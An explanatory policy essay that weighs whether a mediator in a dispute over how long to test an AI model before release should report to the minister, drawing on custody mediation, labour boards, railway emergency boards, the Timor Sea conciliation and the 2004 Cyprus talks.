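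Parents whose talks failed had more mixed views. Depner and colleagues compared those who went back to court with a recommendation and those who went back without one. Parents with a recommendation were less happy with the mediation itself, by about 11 percentage points on average. But 64 percent of them were satisfied with the results of the session, against 55 percent of those without one, and 73 percent were satisfied with their next steps, against 63 percent. The researchers thought it possible that these parents disliked being judged and were still glad that somebody had suggested a way forward, but said their survey could not settle this.

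### Which system produces more agreements?

None of the statewide studies splits agreement rates by model, so they can't show whether recommendations help or hinder settlement. In 1991, 42 percent of all families had reached an agreement by the end of the study, 32 percent had failed to reach one, and the rest had not finished. The Administrative Office of the Courts' *Snapshot Study 2008* covers 1,834 sessions, in which parents agreed 46 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the issue.

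The newest figures come from the Judicial Council of California's *2025 Child Custody Mediation Outcomes Study Quick Facts* (2025), which counted 1,239 cases in 35 courts over two weeks in May 2025. Sixty percent of the sessions followed the recommending model, 34 percent were confidential and 6 percent mixed the two. This study doesn't report agreements separately for each model either, and its categories would make a comparison awkward because, when talks fail completely, a confidential mediator records "no agreement" while a recommending counsellor records a recommendation. A California bill in the 2021–2022 session, in a draft reproduced by LegiPlex, would have required the state to collect the data for this comparison.

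Even a published comparison would be hard to interpret, because the counties may handle different mixes of cases. In 2008, parents working out their first visitation order agreed in 58 percent of cases, while those who wanted to change an existing order agreed in 40 percent. At those rates, a county where first orders made up half the cases would have an agreement rate of 49 percent, and one where they made up a fifth would have a rate of about 44 percent, even if the mediators' reports had no effect.

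In the early 1990s, Los Angeles and San Francisco kept mediation confidential, while San Diego and Sacramento allowed recommendations. The counties weren't assigned to these systems at random, and their courts, lawyers and mediators may differ in many other ways that affect how parents feel and whether they settle. Counties with the same system also varied a lot. The surveys had no question about the system itself, so it's unclear which part of it parents were reacting to.

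### Lawyers who advised silence

Other research from California is more worrying, and suggests that people may be less frank with a powerful mediator. The NIJ Journal, a US Justice Department publication, reported that researchers were surprised to learn that mothers' lawyers often told them not to mention domestic abuse to the mediator. The researchers then looked at the results of mediation and concluded that the lawyers might be right, because women who mentioned abuse often fared worse.

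Two of these researchers, Dennis Saccuzzo and Nancy Johnson, worked on *Mandatory Custody Mediation in San Diego, California, 1996*, which sampled every seventh case in that city's family court. San Diego was one of the counties that let mediators make recommendations. But some mediators may have misjudged abuse or doubted the women who reported it, and the cases in which women reported abuse may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. The secrecy rules may therefore not have been the main problem.

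The lawyers' reasoning would still apply to Larkfield. If the engineer's opinion influences the minister, a careful lawyer will ask how the engineer might react to a failed test before letting her see the result. If the lawyer can't tell, the safest advice is to withhold it. The engineer would then be trying to settle a safety dispute without knowing about the most important safety problem.

### When the mediator may become the judge

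A field experiment from the 1980s points in a more encouraging direction. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, worked with real disputes at a community mediation centre. They assigned the people in dispute and the third parties at random to one of three arrangements, which differed only in what happened if the parties failed to agree:

- In plain mediation, the hearing ended.
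- In the second arrangement, the mediator became an arbitrator and decided the dispute.
- In the third, a different person who had not attended the mediation arbitrated.

People whose mediator might later decide their case tried harder to solve the problem, and were less hostile and competitive, than people in plain mediation. Those whose case might go to a separate arbitrator fell in between. People were randomly assigned to these groups, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the California surveys.

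People may behave better because they know that the dispute will end in a decision, or because they know that the mediator will make that decision. The third arrangement helps to separate these explanations. Adding a separate arbitrator to plain mediation guarantees a decision without giving the mediator power to make it, and moving that power to the mediator then changes only who decides. The separate arbitrator produced results between those of the other two arrangements, so both factors probably matter.

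The main results concern behaviour during the hearing, so they are not enough to conclude that the engineer should have more influence over the outcome. A calmer hearing may lead to more agreements, but it is not the same as agreement. A party can also be polite and propose solutions while hiding a damaging fact, and may be especially polite to a mediator who will later decide the case. The experiment and the California research could therefore both be right, because parties behave better with a mediator who has influence but may also be less honest.

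The results also apply only imperfectly to reports. An arbitrator's decision binds the parties, but the minister could ignore the engineer's recommendation. The less often he follows such advice, the weaker the effect should be. Also, when plain mediation failed at the centre, the hearing ended. Larkfield and the ministry already expect a court to decide if they fail, so they are closer to the people who faced a separate arbitrator. The engineer's influence might add only the second, smaller step.

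### Ways to report without silencing the parties

Several remedies are meant to keep the benefits of a report while protecting what the parties say in private. People have used all of them, but hardly anyone has tested whether they lead to more agreements.

| Remedy | Where people have used it | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report only the outcome | Confidential courts in California | Parents there felt slightly less pressure; the effect on agreement is unknown |
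| Let the parties comment on a draft | The French NCP in the Shein case | The NCP amended its text, but Shein still rejected the findings |
| Separate the mediator from the person who judges or recommends | The 1987 experiment; some California counties | Tested by random assignment, but for behaviour and with a binding decision |
| Delay publication | The Dutch NCP in the Perfetti Van Melle case | The parties settled, but perhaps they would have done so anyway |
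| Report imminent danger at once | Custody mediation in California | Mediators use it; the effect on frankness is unknown |

**Reporting only the outcome** is the simplest remedy and the one people have the most experience with. It gives the public almost nothing to judge, so it suits a dispute about contract terms better than one about whether a model is dangerous. The mandate could add the agreed text to the report without making the parties much less frank, because both approve that text.

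**A right to comment** mainly protects against mistakes. Larkfield could point out that the engineer had confused two versions of its model, or that a paragraph would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. This makes sharing technical details less risky, but it doesn't help a company that fears an accurate report. Comments can also turn into a second negotiation over the wording. A limit of five working days, with a right to attach a short reply, would keep this from using up most of the 60 days.

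Having one person mediate and another make recommendations has the best support. In 2017, a commission on the future of California's courts recommended that every custody dispute start with mediation that can't lead to a recommendation, and that a different person take over if the case went further. By 2019, seven of the eight counties that offered a family both services used different people for them, California Courts reports.

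In the Larkfield dispute, the specialists who rerun the tests could send their findings to the minister, while the engineer reported only the outcome and the agreed text. She would have to withhold Larkfield's private statements from the specialists. The company could then admit to her that it would accept 50 days, without worrying that the number would appear next to its test results. It would still have a reason to keep bad results from the specialists, so before the talks begin, the mandate should list the tests and records they may see.

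Separation has a drawback, too. In the 1987 experiment, mediators were less involved throughout the session when someone else would arbitrate, perhaps because they felt less responsible for the result. The engineer might also give up more easily if she knew that the specialists would send the minister something useful anyway.

Delayed publication works well for negotiating positions but much less well for findings. Nobody needs to know within 60 days that the ministry would have settled for 40 days of testing, so that can be published later for historians. A finding that the model breaks into networks is valuable before the release and may be nearly useless a year later. The chairs of the European code have to stay silent about their reasons until 2030, which is probably too late to help with the code's first review.

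### What should the mediator never keep secret?

**An exception for imminent danger** is the hardest remedy to reject, since few people would want a mediator to withhold a warning that could save lives. The Uniform Mediation Act's drafters stated that section 7 does not stop mediators from reporting threatened harm to the appropriate authorities. In California's 2025 study, mediators referred 18 of 1,224 sessions between parents (about 1.5 percent) to Child Protective Services, so they seem to use the exception rarely.

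The Act also limits how others can use such a statement. According to notes published by the Maine Legislature, if a court admits a statement about child abuse to protect the child, the rest of the mediation stays privileged in that case, and the statement itself stays privileged in the parents' divorce. The engineer's mandate could copy this. Suppose Larkfield tells her that one of its test agents has got into a hospital's network. She would warn the cybersecurity agency the same day, but the ministry could not use Larkfield's admission in court to win its 120 days, so Larkfield would lose less by telling her. The protection would be incomplete, because the minister would still know what had happened.

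The mandate must also define "imminent" narrowly. If the word covered any sign that a model might be dangerous, it would cover the whole dispute, and Larkfield would assume that anything it told the engineer would reach the minister. Most bad test results concern what an unreleased model could do later. A workable exception might cover harm that has already begun or is likely before the talks end, including theft of the model or a plan to release it during the 60 days. If an agent is already inside a hospital's network, the engineer should probably have to report it sooner than the 72 hours allowed in Anthropic's draft bill.

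## Does it matter who receives the report, and what happens if talks fail?

A mediator's report can change what the parties expect to happen if they don't agree, and the size of the effect depends largely on who receives it. The evidence comes from mines, railways, a maritime boundary and the division of Cyprus, and none of it concerns AI.

### How a report can create a deal or prevent one

In another invented version of the Larkfield dispute, the legislature may impose a 60-day test if the talks fail. If the legislature does nothing, Larkfield can release its model at once. Larkfield puts the chance of a law at 20 percent, so it expects 12 days of testing on average. The ministry puts the chance at 80 percent, so it expects 48 days. If the talks fail, each side would also lose time and legal fees worth as much to it as 5 days of testing.

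Larkfield will therefore accept at most 17 days (12 plus 5), and the ministry wants at least 43 (48 minus 5). No deal exists.

| Situation | Larkfield's estimate | Ministry's estimate | Larkfield accepts at most | Ministry wants at least | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 80% | 17 days | 43 days | None |
| A report brings both to the same view | 50% | 50% | 35 days | 25 days | 25–35 days |
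| The ministry expects a helpful report, and Larkfield thinks legislators will ignore it | 50% | 90% | 35 days | 49 days | None |
| Both expect the report to help the ministry | 90% | 90% | 59 days | 49 days | 49–59 days |

The two sides' losses from failed talks add up to 10 days, a sixth of the 60 days at stake, so a deal is possible as long as the ministry's estimate is no more than about 17 percentage points above Larkfield's. The engineer's report can make a deal possible by bringing the two estimates that close together, even if it doesn't correctly predict what the legislature will do.

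A report that favours one side doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. If both sides expect it to persuade the legislature, the range moves in the ministry's favour but stays 10 days wide. The report does harm when the ministry counts on it and Larkfield expects nobody to act on it, because the ministry then hardens its position and Larkfield sees no reason to concede. The recipient can reduce this risk by announcing beforehand what it will do with the report.

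### Canada's boards and the power to publish

After a long coal strike, Canada passed the Industrial Disputes Investigation Act of 1907, which covered mines, transport and public utilities. Either side in a dispute could ask the minister of labour for a board of three people. The employer and the workers each nominated one member, and those two chose the chair. The board had to try to settle the dispute and, if it failed, send the minister a full report on the facts, the cause of the dispute and what each side ought to do.

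The boards come close to passing the four-part test, although the parties chose two of the three members. Their recommendations were binding only if both sides agreed in writing to accept them, and the minister could not impose the terms. His main power was publicity, since he had to give a copy of the report to any Canadian newspaper that asked. Workers could not strike and employers could not lock them out until the board had finished.

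The early results looked spectacular. David Lloyd George, then the British minister for trade, told Parliament in April 1908 that strikes had been averted or ended in 28 of the first 29 cases, as Hansard (1908) records. Squires (1918), in *Operation of the Industrial Disputes Investigation Act of Canada*, a study for the US government, looked at the whole period to the end of 1916, including the disputes that never reached a board:

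| Type of dispute, 1907–1916 | Number |
|---|---|
| Went to a board, with no strike or lockout | 137 |
| Strike or lockout after the board had reported | 18 |
| Strike or lockout that nobody referred to a board | 178 |

When both sides waited for the board to finish, 88 percent of disputes ended without a stoppage. But the boards were not the only reason. In another 44 disputes, someone applied for a board before any stoppage had begun but no board was formed, and 43 of them also ended peacefully. Applicants had to swear that a strike or lockout would follow without a board, and Squires suspected that this oath could become a formality.

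The strike ban was weak because hardly anyone enforced it. Squires counted 222 strikes and lockouts in the industries covered, of which only 18 were legal. Yet there were just nine prosecutions for illegal stoppages or for encouraging them. Successive ministers left it to the parties or local authorities to bring charges.

The Act worked better on the railways, where 76 of 138 disputes ended without a stoppage, than in mining, where 34 of 109 did. Squires thought parties were most likely to use the Act where they already bargained regularly and respected each other's strength. Sir George Askwith, a British official who studied the Act in 1912, thought its main value was that it let the public learn the cause of a dispute and hear impartial suggestions. He thought a similar system might work almost as well without the ban.

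Publicity has limited power, though. According to Squires, the public took little interest in illegal strikes unless they caused inconvenience. A minister who published the engineer's findings about Larkfield might also find the public uninterested, because an untested model inconveniences nobody until something goes wrong.

### When Congress can impose the terms

In American railway disputes, the president receives the report and cannot impose its recommendations, but Congress can by passing a law. Under the Railway Labor Act, the National Mediation Board, a federal agency, first tries to mediate. If it gives up, the parties must wait 30 days before a strike or lockout. The president can then appoint an emergency board to investigate and recommend terms. In a freight dispute, the board normally has 30 days to report, and strikes and lockouts remain banned for another 30 days after that.

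In 2022, about 115,000 freight workers in twelve unions were in dispute with the major railroads. The emergency board that President Joe Biden appointed in July recommended raises of 24 percent over five years, but not the paid sick leave the unions wanted. In September, a day before a strike would have become legal, union leaders and the railroads agreed on terms close to the board's, with some added protection for workers who took time off for medical appointments.

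Members of four unions rejected the terms. With a strike possible from December 9, Biden asked Congress to impose the September agreement on everyone. The House passed the bill on November 30, the Senate passed it by 80 votes to 15 the next day, and Biden signed it on December 2. The House had also voted to add seven days of paid sick leave, but that measure failed in the Senate, where it won 52–43 but needed 60 votes.

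Congress prevented the strike but did not produce an agreement, because it overruled the workers who had voted no. The railroads could reasonably have expected Congress to adopt something close to the board's terms, which probably made them less interested in offering sick leave. Several of them agreed to paid sick days in separate talks the following year, so their refusal in 2022 was not final.

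If Congress regularly imposed whatever the emergency boards recommended, they would be arbitrators in all but name.

### Two boards and a strike on Long Island

The more recent dispute at the Long Island Rail Road (LIRR), a commuter line in New York, shows what can happen when the parties disagree about how much a report matters. A special procedure for commuter railroads allows two emergency boards and a much longer ban on stoppages. Five unions representing around 3,500 workers went through the whole procedure in 2025 and 2026.

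The two sides agreed on raises of 3, 3 and 3.5 percent for the first three years. The unions wanted a fourth year with a raise of 6.5 percent, while the railroad wanted the three-year pattern that its parent, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), had set with other unions. On October 17, 2025, the first board recommended a fourth-year raise of 4.5 percent and rejected nearly all of the railroad's proposed changes to work rules.

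The unions then told the railroad that any new proposal must be worth at least as much as the board's terms in this report, without concessions from workers to pay for it. The railroad rejected this condition and complained that the board had upset its established bargaining pattern. The two sides exchanged letters and emails but did not meet, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 254* (2026).

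The second board had to choose the more reasonable of two final offers instead of writing its own terms, and again its choice was not binding. The unions now asked for a 5 percent raise in the fourth year, and the railroad offered 3 percent. On March 16, 2026, the board chose the unions' offer. It considered the railroad's offer less reasonable regardless of the raises because the railroad had insisted on all of its work-rule changes, as quoted in the Transportation Communications Union's *Presidential Emergency Board Sides with Rail Labor Unions in LIRR Contract Dispute* (2026).

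The railroad rejected this report as well (Lassen, 2026, *Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR*). The ban on stoppages expired in mid-May, and the unions went on strike. The dispute ended with a deal, according to the Transportation Communications Union's *Deal Reached on LIRR*.

The statute did attach some consequences to the second board's choice. Workers who strike against a railroad's winning offer lose their unemployment benefits, and a railroad that rejects the unions' winning offer loses access to any strike insurance it shares with other railroads. Two reports in the unions' favour probably strengthened their position, but the penalties were evidently too small to make the LIRR accept, and it still preferred a strike to the terms both boards had found reasonable.

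### Compelled to talk about the Timor Sea

In 2016, Timor-Leste used an unusual provision of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to force Australia into conciliation over their maritime boundary. Australia had opted out of binding rulings on such boundaries in 2002, as the convention allows, but a state that opts out may still have to accept conciliation under Annex V. Australia objected that the conciliation commission had no authority over the dispute. After a hearing, the five commissioners rejected the objection in September 2016. This was the only part of the process in which they could make a binding decision.

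Australia then took part fully. If it had stayed away, the commission could have continued and written a report without it.

The commissioners held most meetings with one government at a time, and nobody kept a formal written record. Each government decided whether the other could see what it had submitted. Neither could use the other's statements in a later court case, and the commissioners could not serve in one. The public saw an opening session online and received regular press releases. This seems a sensible compromise for a dispute that affected many people who took no part in the talks.

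In October 2016, the commission proposed steps to build trust. Timor-Leste would withdraw two arbitrations against Australia. Australia would remove a disputed area from its offer of new oil exploration permits and commit to negotiating a permanent boundary. The two governments would also clear the way to end a 2006 treaty that had postponed the boundary question. They largely followed these proposals, although Australia left it to Timor-Leste to terminate the treaty.

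The *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018) explains that these steps made both governments give up positions they had kept as leverage in case the talks failed. Each side left itself slightly worse off if there was no deal, to show that it wanted one. Few parties would do this without a third party to coordinate the timing, since whoever moved first would be exposed.

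The commission circulated its own ideas for a settlement in March 2017, expecting strong resistance. On August 30, the governments agreed on a boundary and on how to share revenue from Greater Sunrise, the largest known gas resource in the area. They signed the treaty on March 6, 2018, two months before the commission issued its report.

The report officially went to the UN Secretary-General, whose only task was to pass it on to the two governments. If conciliation had failed, the commission would still have had to publish its conclusions on the facts and the law, or at least send them to both governments. According to a Timor-Leste government newsletter hosted by the research group La'o Hamutuk, both countries would then have had to negotiate in good faith on the basis of the report.

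The commission considered it very important that such a report remain possible, even though both governments wanted to settle before it was written. The commission was judging its own work, but Bankes also calls the conciliation a great success in an outside legal commentary, *When Crocodiles and Kangaroos Dance Together, Anything is Possible*. The dispute may have been unusually ready for settlement, since it was damaging an otherwise close relationship and both governments had come to prefer a compromise to the existing situation.

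One part of the dispute remained unresolved. Timor-Leste wanted the gas piped to its own coast, while the companies with the licence preferred an existing plant in Darwin, Australia. The commission hired an expert to compare the two plans but deliberately did not recommend either. Deadlines in December 2017 and February 2018 passed without a decision. There was no obvious penalty for missing them, and a decision had to satisfy the companies as well as the two governments.

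### Cyprus and a divided Security Council

In 2004, the leaders of the Greek and Turkish Cypriots gave their mediator more power over the text of a settlement. They agreed to negotiate from an existing UN plan for reuniting the island, and to let Secretary-General Kofi Annan settle any points still open at the end of March. Voters in both communities would then decide in separate referendums whether to accept the result, before Cyprus joined the European Union on May 1.

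The talks failed and Annan completed the text on March 31. On April 24, Greek Cypriots rejected it by three to one and Turkish Cypriots approved it by two to one. The plan needed approval from both sides, so it never took effect.

The most convincing explanation is what each side would face without a settlement. Cyprus would enter the EU either way, so Greek Cypriots could vote no and still join, while Turkish Cypriots expected to remain isolated. The deadline was real, but it put much more pressure on Turkish Cypriots than on Greek Cypriots.

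The Security Council could have strengthened the plan. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Cyprus* (2004), dated April 16, Annan asked the Council to decide several matters before the referendums. A draft resolution would have created a new UN mission and an arms embargo if both communities approved the plan. This might have reassured Greek Cypriots who doubted that Turkey would keep its side of the deal. Fourteen members voted in favour on April 21, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that the Council should not act before the referendums. The Greek Cypriot majority against the plan was so large that a united Council would probably not have changed the result.

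After the vote, Annan sent the Council a second report, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004). He argued that the Turkish Cypriots' vote had removed any reason to isolate them, and asked the Council to encourage states to lift unnecessary restrictions. He also described in detail how each side had negotiated, and was more critical of the Greek Cypriots. Their leader, Tassos Papadopoulos, objected in a long letter. Annan (2004) replied in *Identical letters dated 15 June 2004 from the Secretary-General* that he disagreed with most of it.

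The Council never endorsed Annan's recommendation on the restrictions. Although the mediator had reported frankly to one of the most powerful bodies in the world, the main visible result was an argument about the report.

### Why a powerful recipient isn't enough

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who receives the report, but they show that a more powerful recipient does not always produce more agreements.

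| Dispute | What the recipient or legislature could do | How predictable was that? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US freight rail, 2022 | Congress could impose terms | Fairly predictable, except on sick leave | Congress imposed the terms |
| Long Island, 2025–26 | The president could appoint a second board; Congress could step in | The procedure was clear, but the railroad rejected both reports | Strike, then a deal |
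| Timor Sea, 2016–18 | The Secretary-General could only forward the report | Fully predictable; the duty to negotiate would follow | Treaty |
| Cyprus, 2004 | The Security Council could add guarantees or pressure | Unpredictable, because any permanent member could veto | One side rejected the plan |

The most successful talks, between Timor-Leste and Australia, were the ones whose report went to the weakest recipient. Both countries knew what would happen to the report, and most of the pressure to settle came from the conciliation itself and their wish for better relations. In Cyprus, the recipient was strong but divided, so neither side could reliably predict what it would do.

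Unity is therefore useful because it makes the default outcome easier to predict. An American AI developer in late 2026 would struggle to predict what Congress would do with a report on model testing, when even the Trump administration could not agree on an executive order to oversee a standards body. The outcome was easier to predict under the European AI Act, because developers' legal duties would apply whether or not the talks on the code succeeded.

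A predictable recipient could also make a modest promise about how to respond. In the Larkfield dispute, the minister might promise to answer the engineer's report within 14 days and to give written reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Larkfield still could not be sure of the result, but either side would find it harder to assume that the report would be ignored.

### Who pays for the waiting?

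A freeze on action during the talks gives the mediator time, but it usually disadvantages one side more than the other. Squires pointed out that Canadian employers could keep operating and prepare for a strike while a board sat, but workers lost the chance to strike when it would hurt employers most. He believed this caused most of the illegal strikes.

On Long Island, nearly nine months passed between the end of mediation and the first day the unions could strike. The workers had not had a raise since 2022, according to *Second Presidential Emergency Board sides with LIRR unions again in contract dispute* (Rodriguez, 2026). Either final offer would give them back pay, which made the wait less costly.

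Suppose the mandate in the Larkfield dispute forbids the company to release its model during the 60 days of talks. Its rival could launch first, while the ministry would get half of the 120-day delay it asked for without conceding anything, so it would have little reason to hurry. The mandate could correct this by letting specialists test the model during the talks and counting those days towards any final testing period. If the parties then agreed on 45 days of testing, Larkfield could release the model on day 60.

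As another safeguard, Canada's Act let a board report that one party was using the delay to prolong an unfair situation, and that party then faced the same fines as for an illegal stoppage. This would be harder to use against a ministry, but the engineer could be allowed to end the freeze early if the ministry stopped negotiating.

Fixed deadlines have a similar problem. They prevent endless talks, but the Timor Sea commissioners believed that the governments would not have agreed if the commission had had to report in June 2017. They saw the twelve-month limit mainly as protection against an unproductive process. The safest arrangement is probably a firm deadline that the parties can extend only by mutual agreement. Neither side can then drag out the talks alone, but they can continue if they are close to a deal.

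### Do parties save their concessions for the report?

The main objection to a reporting mediator is that parties will stop bargaining and wait for the report, which labour researchers call a chilling effect. Suppose everyone expects the engineer to recommend the midpoint between the last two offers. The ministry is asking for 120 days and Larkfield is offering none, so she would recommend 60. If Larkfield raises its offer to 40, she would recommend 80. Each day the company concedes in the talks adds half a day to her recommendation, which gives it a reason to hold back.

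Some evidence suggests that this happens. Squires found that Canadian boards often split the difference because there was no accepted standard for a fair wage. Workers therefore felt they had to "ask enough to make it worth while to arbitrate". On Long Island, four of the five unions applied for mediation before holding any bargaining sessions with the railroad. The first emergency board also found that the railroad had not properly pursued its work-rule proposals in negotiations before bringing them to the board.

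In Cyprus, both sides knew that Annan would complete the text if they didn't. The Greek Cypriots refused to rank their demands and did not provide a full list until the last week of talks. The Turkish Cypriots never made a proposal on territory. But there are other possible explanations for these delays. Each side's confidential papers or meetings tended to leak to the press, and Papadopoulos may not have wanted a deal on these terms.

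Other evidence points the opposite way. Timor-Leste and Australia made their largest concessions before there was any report. The freight unions and railroads reached their September 2022 agreement after the board's report, using it as a starting point. On Long Island, the two sides moved much closer on pay between the first board and the second. The unions lowered their demand for the fourth year from 6.5 to 5 percent, and the railroad, which had not offered a fourth year, offered a 3 percent raise for it.

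The Long Island movement may have happened because the second board had to pick one side's complete offer. That rule gives each side a reason to look moderate, since an extreme offer will probably lose. In the Timor Sea, a failed conciliation would have led to conclusions on the facts and the law, so neither government could expect to gain by exaggerating its demands. Parties seem most likely to hold back concessions when they expect the third party to split the difference.

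AI safety disputes face this risk because there is no accepted standard for how long to test a model, just as Canadian boards had none for wages. The engineer's mandate could require her to base her recommendation on the test results and forbid her to use the parties' offers. This would remove Larkfield's reason to keep its offer at zero, provided the company believed she would follow the rule.

She could also choose between two final offers, as the second Long Island board did. If Larkfield offered 45 days and the ministry still wanted 120, the company would have a good chance of winning, so the ministry would have a reason to ask for less. But she could end up making a bad recommendation if both offers were too low. Suppose Larkfield offers 10 days, a minister who wants good publicity asks for 20, and the specialists need 40 to check whether the model can break into a hospital's network.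 The engineer should then be able to reject both offers and explain why.

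## Does it matter who the mediator is and how hard they push?

A good mandate won't help the engineer if Larkfield and the ministry don't believe her. Research on mediators has found that someone who wants only an agreement may be the hardest person to believe. The evidence comes from wars, international crises and laboratory disputes, and none of it concerns AI.

### Why an honest broker may not be believed

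After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. His envoy warned the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that without a settlement the British would fight and the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was correct but did not prevent the war.

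Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) explains this kind of failure with a mathematical model. One party holds something valuable and doesn't know whether the other side would fight for it. A concession makes a fight less likely but is wasted if the other side is bluffing. The mediator has her own, possibly wrong, information about the other side and can report it truthfully or lie.

Suppose the holder has 60 points out of 100. In a conflict it would keep 40 on average and suffer costs worth another 30. If it concedes nothing, it thinks there is an even chance that the other side will fight. The mediator's information is right 60 percent of the time. If the holder believes her, Kydd's formulas give these results:

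| What the mediator has learned | What she tells the holder | Points the holder gives up | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side is probably bluffing | It is bluffing | 10 | 20% |
| The other side is probably bluffing | It will fight | 18 | 3% |
| The other side will probably fight | It will fight | 18 | 5% |
| The other side will probably fight | It is bluffing | 10 | 30% |

A mediator who only wants to avoid conflict will warn of a fight whatever she has learned, because the warning makes conflict less likely. A holder who understands this will ignore the warning.

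A mediator who also cares how much the holder keeps has a reason to tell it when a concession is unnecessary, so the holder has reason to believe her when she warns that one is needed. Kydd thinks this is why the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin succeeded in Belgrade in June 1999. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so Slobodan Milosevic could believe its warning that the threat of a NATO ground invasion was serious. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat wasn't important.

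In this example, the mediator needs a lot of sympathy for the holder to report honestly. If a conflict would be as bad for her as for the holder, she has to care about the holder's share at least 78 percent as much as the holder does. Above 138 percent, she would lie in the other direction and encourage the holder to concede too little. Both limits fall if a conflict would be less bad for her. If it were only a third as bad for her as for the holder, 26 percent would be enough.

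The engineer would therefore be easier to believe if she had little to lose from a failed mediation. Her fee should be the same whether or not the parties agree, and the minister shouldn't choose future mediators by counting their deals. Otherwise, when she tells Larkfield that the ministry will go to court over anything less than 40 days, the company has to ask whether she would say so even if it weren't true, just to get a deal.

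### What is neutrality good for?

Kydd's model starts after the mediator has obtained her information. In a real dispute she has to get it first, and Larkfield may refuse to show its test results to someone who openly sides with the ministry. A neutral mediator is more likely to get access and honest answers. Sympathy for one side also doesn't replace the independent information that Fey and Ramsay consider essential in disputes over resolve.

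The model also assumes a single dispute in which the mediator risks nothing by lying. A mediator who will keep dealing with both sides can't lie so freely. Svensson (2013) makes this argument in *Research on Bias in Mediation* about insiders, such as religious and civic leaders, who stay in the community after the talks end and have to protect their reputations.

A reporting duty might also give even a strictly neutral mediator a reason to be honest. Suppose the engineer tells Larkfield that the ministry has already hired lawyers, and her report must later list the main facts she gave each side. If she made this up, the ministry will read it and object. The mandate would have to let each side mark some facts as confidential, though.

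The neutral mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to be willing to end some talks on purpose. Kydd, writing about earlier models of this kind, doubted that anyone who wants peace would do so.

### How have biased mediators done?

Svensson studied civil wars between 1989 and 2003 and found that mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. The explanation is that a peace deal usually requires the government to recognise the rebels and give them some power, which it fears they will misuse. The rebels make their promises easier to believe by accepting a mediator from the government's side.

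Something similar could happen when a ministry lets a developer such as Larkfield release a model in return for promised repairs. Once the model is out, the ministry loses most of its influence. Larkfield might reassure the ministry by accepting a mediator known to favour strict testing. This is only an analogy, since Larkfield isn't a rebel army and a court can enforce its written promise.

Peace agreements brokered by neutral and biased mediators also differ in content. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators sacrifice the quality of an agreement to reach it quickly, while biased ones make sure that it protects their side. Agreements with biased mediators more often provided for power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. Earlier research had linked such terms to lasting peace, but Svensson measured what the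 agreements contained, not how long the peace held. Mediators who favoured the government also tended to secure amnesties for its side, which may let people who abused human rights go free.

The engineer could make the neutral mediator's mistake on day 59 by accepting "45 days of testing" without settling who runs the tests or what happens if the model fails them. Her mandate can reduce this risk by listing the points that any agreement must cover.

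These studies don't isolate the effect of bias. Svensson reports which mediators did better, but not by how much, and counts a mediation as biased if any of the mediators favoured a side, so some of the success may have come from mixed teams. Kydd cites research by Christopher Gelpi on crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a state challenging another did worse when the mediator was its own ally. That fits the theory, but many of these mediators were great powers that could also reward or punish their allies. Burcu Savun's estimates, by contrast, point to the importance of how much the mediator knows.

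Other work suggests that bias matters only in combination with other factors. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, found that a mediating state's impartiality and its interest in the dispute affect success only in combination. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, conclude, partly from laboratory research, that a mediator who is closer to one side can be effective, especially when she acts even-handedly. The engineer could therefore have well-known views about testing and still give both sides equal time and the same information.

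Even if the engineer treats both parties equally, they may not see her as fair. When Norway mediated in Sri Lanka, it supported the peace organisation of the Tamil Tigers, the weaker side, and many in the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as biased. If the ministry had too few specialists to understand Larkfield's tests, the engineer might lend it some of hers. This would probably improve the talks, but Larkfield could reasonably complain that she was helping its opponent.

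### Messages, proposals and pressure

Researchers often distinguish three styles of mediation. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) describes mediators who help the parties communicate, those who formulate possible agreements, and those who manipulate the parties with sanctions or rewards. The same person can use all three styles in one dispute.

An earlier article with the same main title, by Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), combined historical data on international crises with negotiation experiments. In both, mediated crises were more likely to end in agreement. In the experiments, they also ended sooner and left the parties more satisfied. Manipulation was more likely to produce a good outcome than communication alone.

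Pressure doesn't suit everyone, though. In *Cultural contingencies of mediation*, Salmon, Gelfand and colleagues (2013) paired 55 American students with 55 Turkish students to negotiate by video link over an invented dispute about an apartment building. They randomly assigned the pairs to a computer mediator that suggested terms, one that also used threats and rewards, or no mediator. They designed the program so that participants would think it was a person.

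Pressure from the mediator produced more efficient agreements when the students distrusted each other, resisted mediation or were unwilling to concede. An agreement is more efficient if it leaves less room to improve one side's result without hurting the other's. Pressure made agreements less efficient when the students were already cooperative, perhaps because they resented it. With 55 pairs in three groups, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. An apartment dispute between students is also very different from a dispute over releasing an AI model.

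Agreements reached under pressure may also do less to end the underlying conflict. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) analysed international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements, while help with communication did the most to reduce tension in the long run. One likely reason is that a threat or reward changes what a party will accept only while it lasts. If Larkfield agrees to 50 days because the minister has threatened its government contracts, it may look for a way out once the contracts are safe. Beardsley and colleagues recommend a balance of styles.

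The engineer has no money to offer and no penalties to threaten, so her report is her only source of pressure. She can legitimately tell Larkfield that the minister will read the specialists' findings on day 60, but threatening it with a bad report is the coercion that the Uniform Mediation Act is meant to prevent. The research on manipulation is little help in predicting how well a report would work, because the mediators studied had real rewards and punishments.

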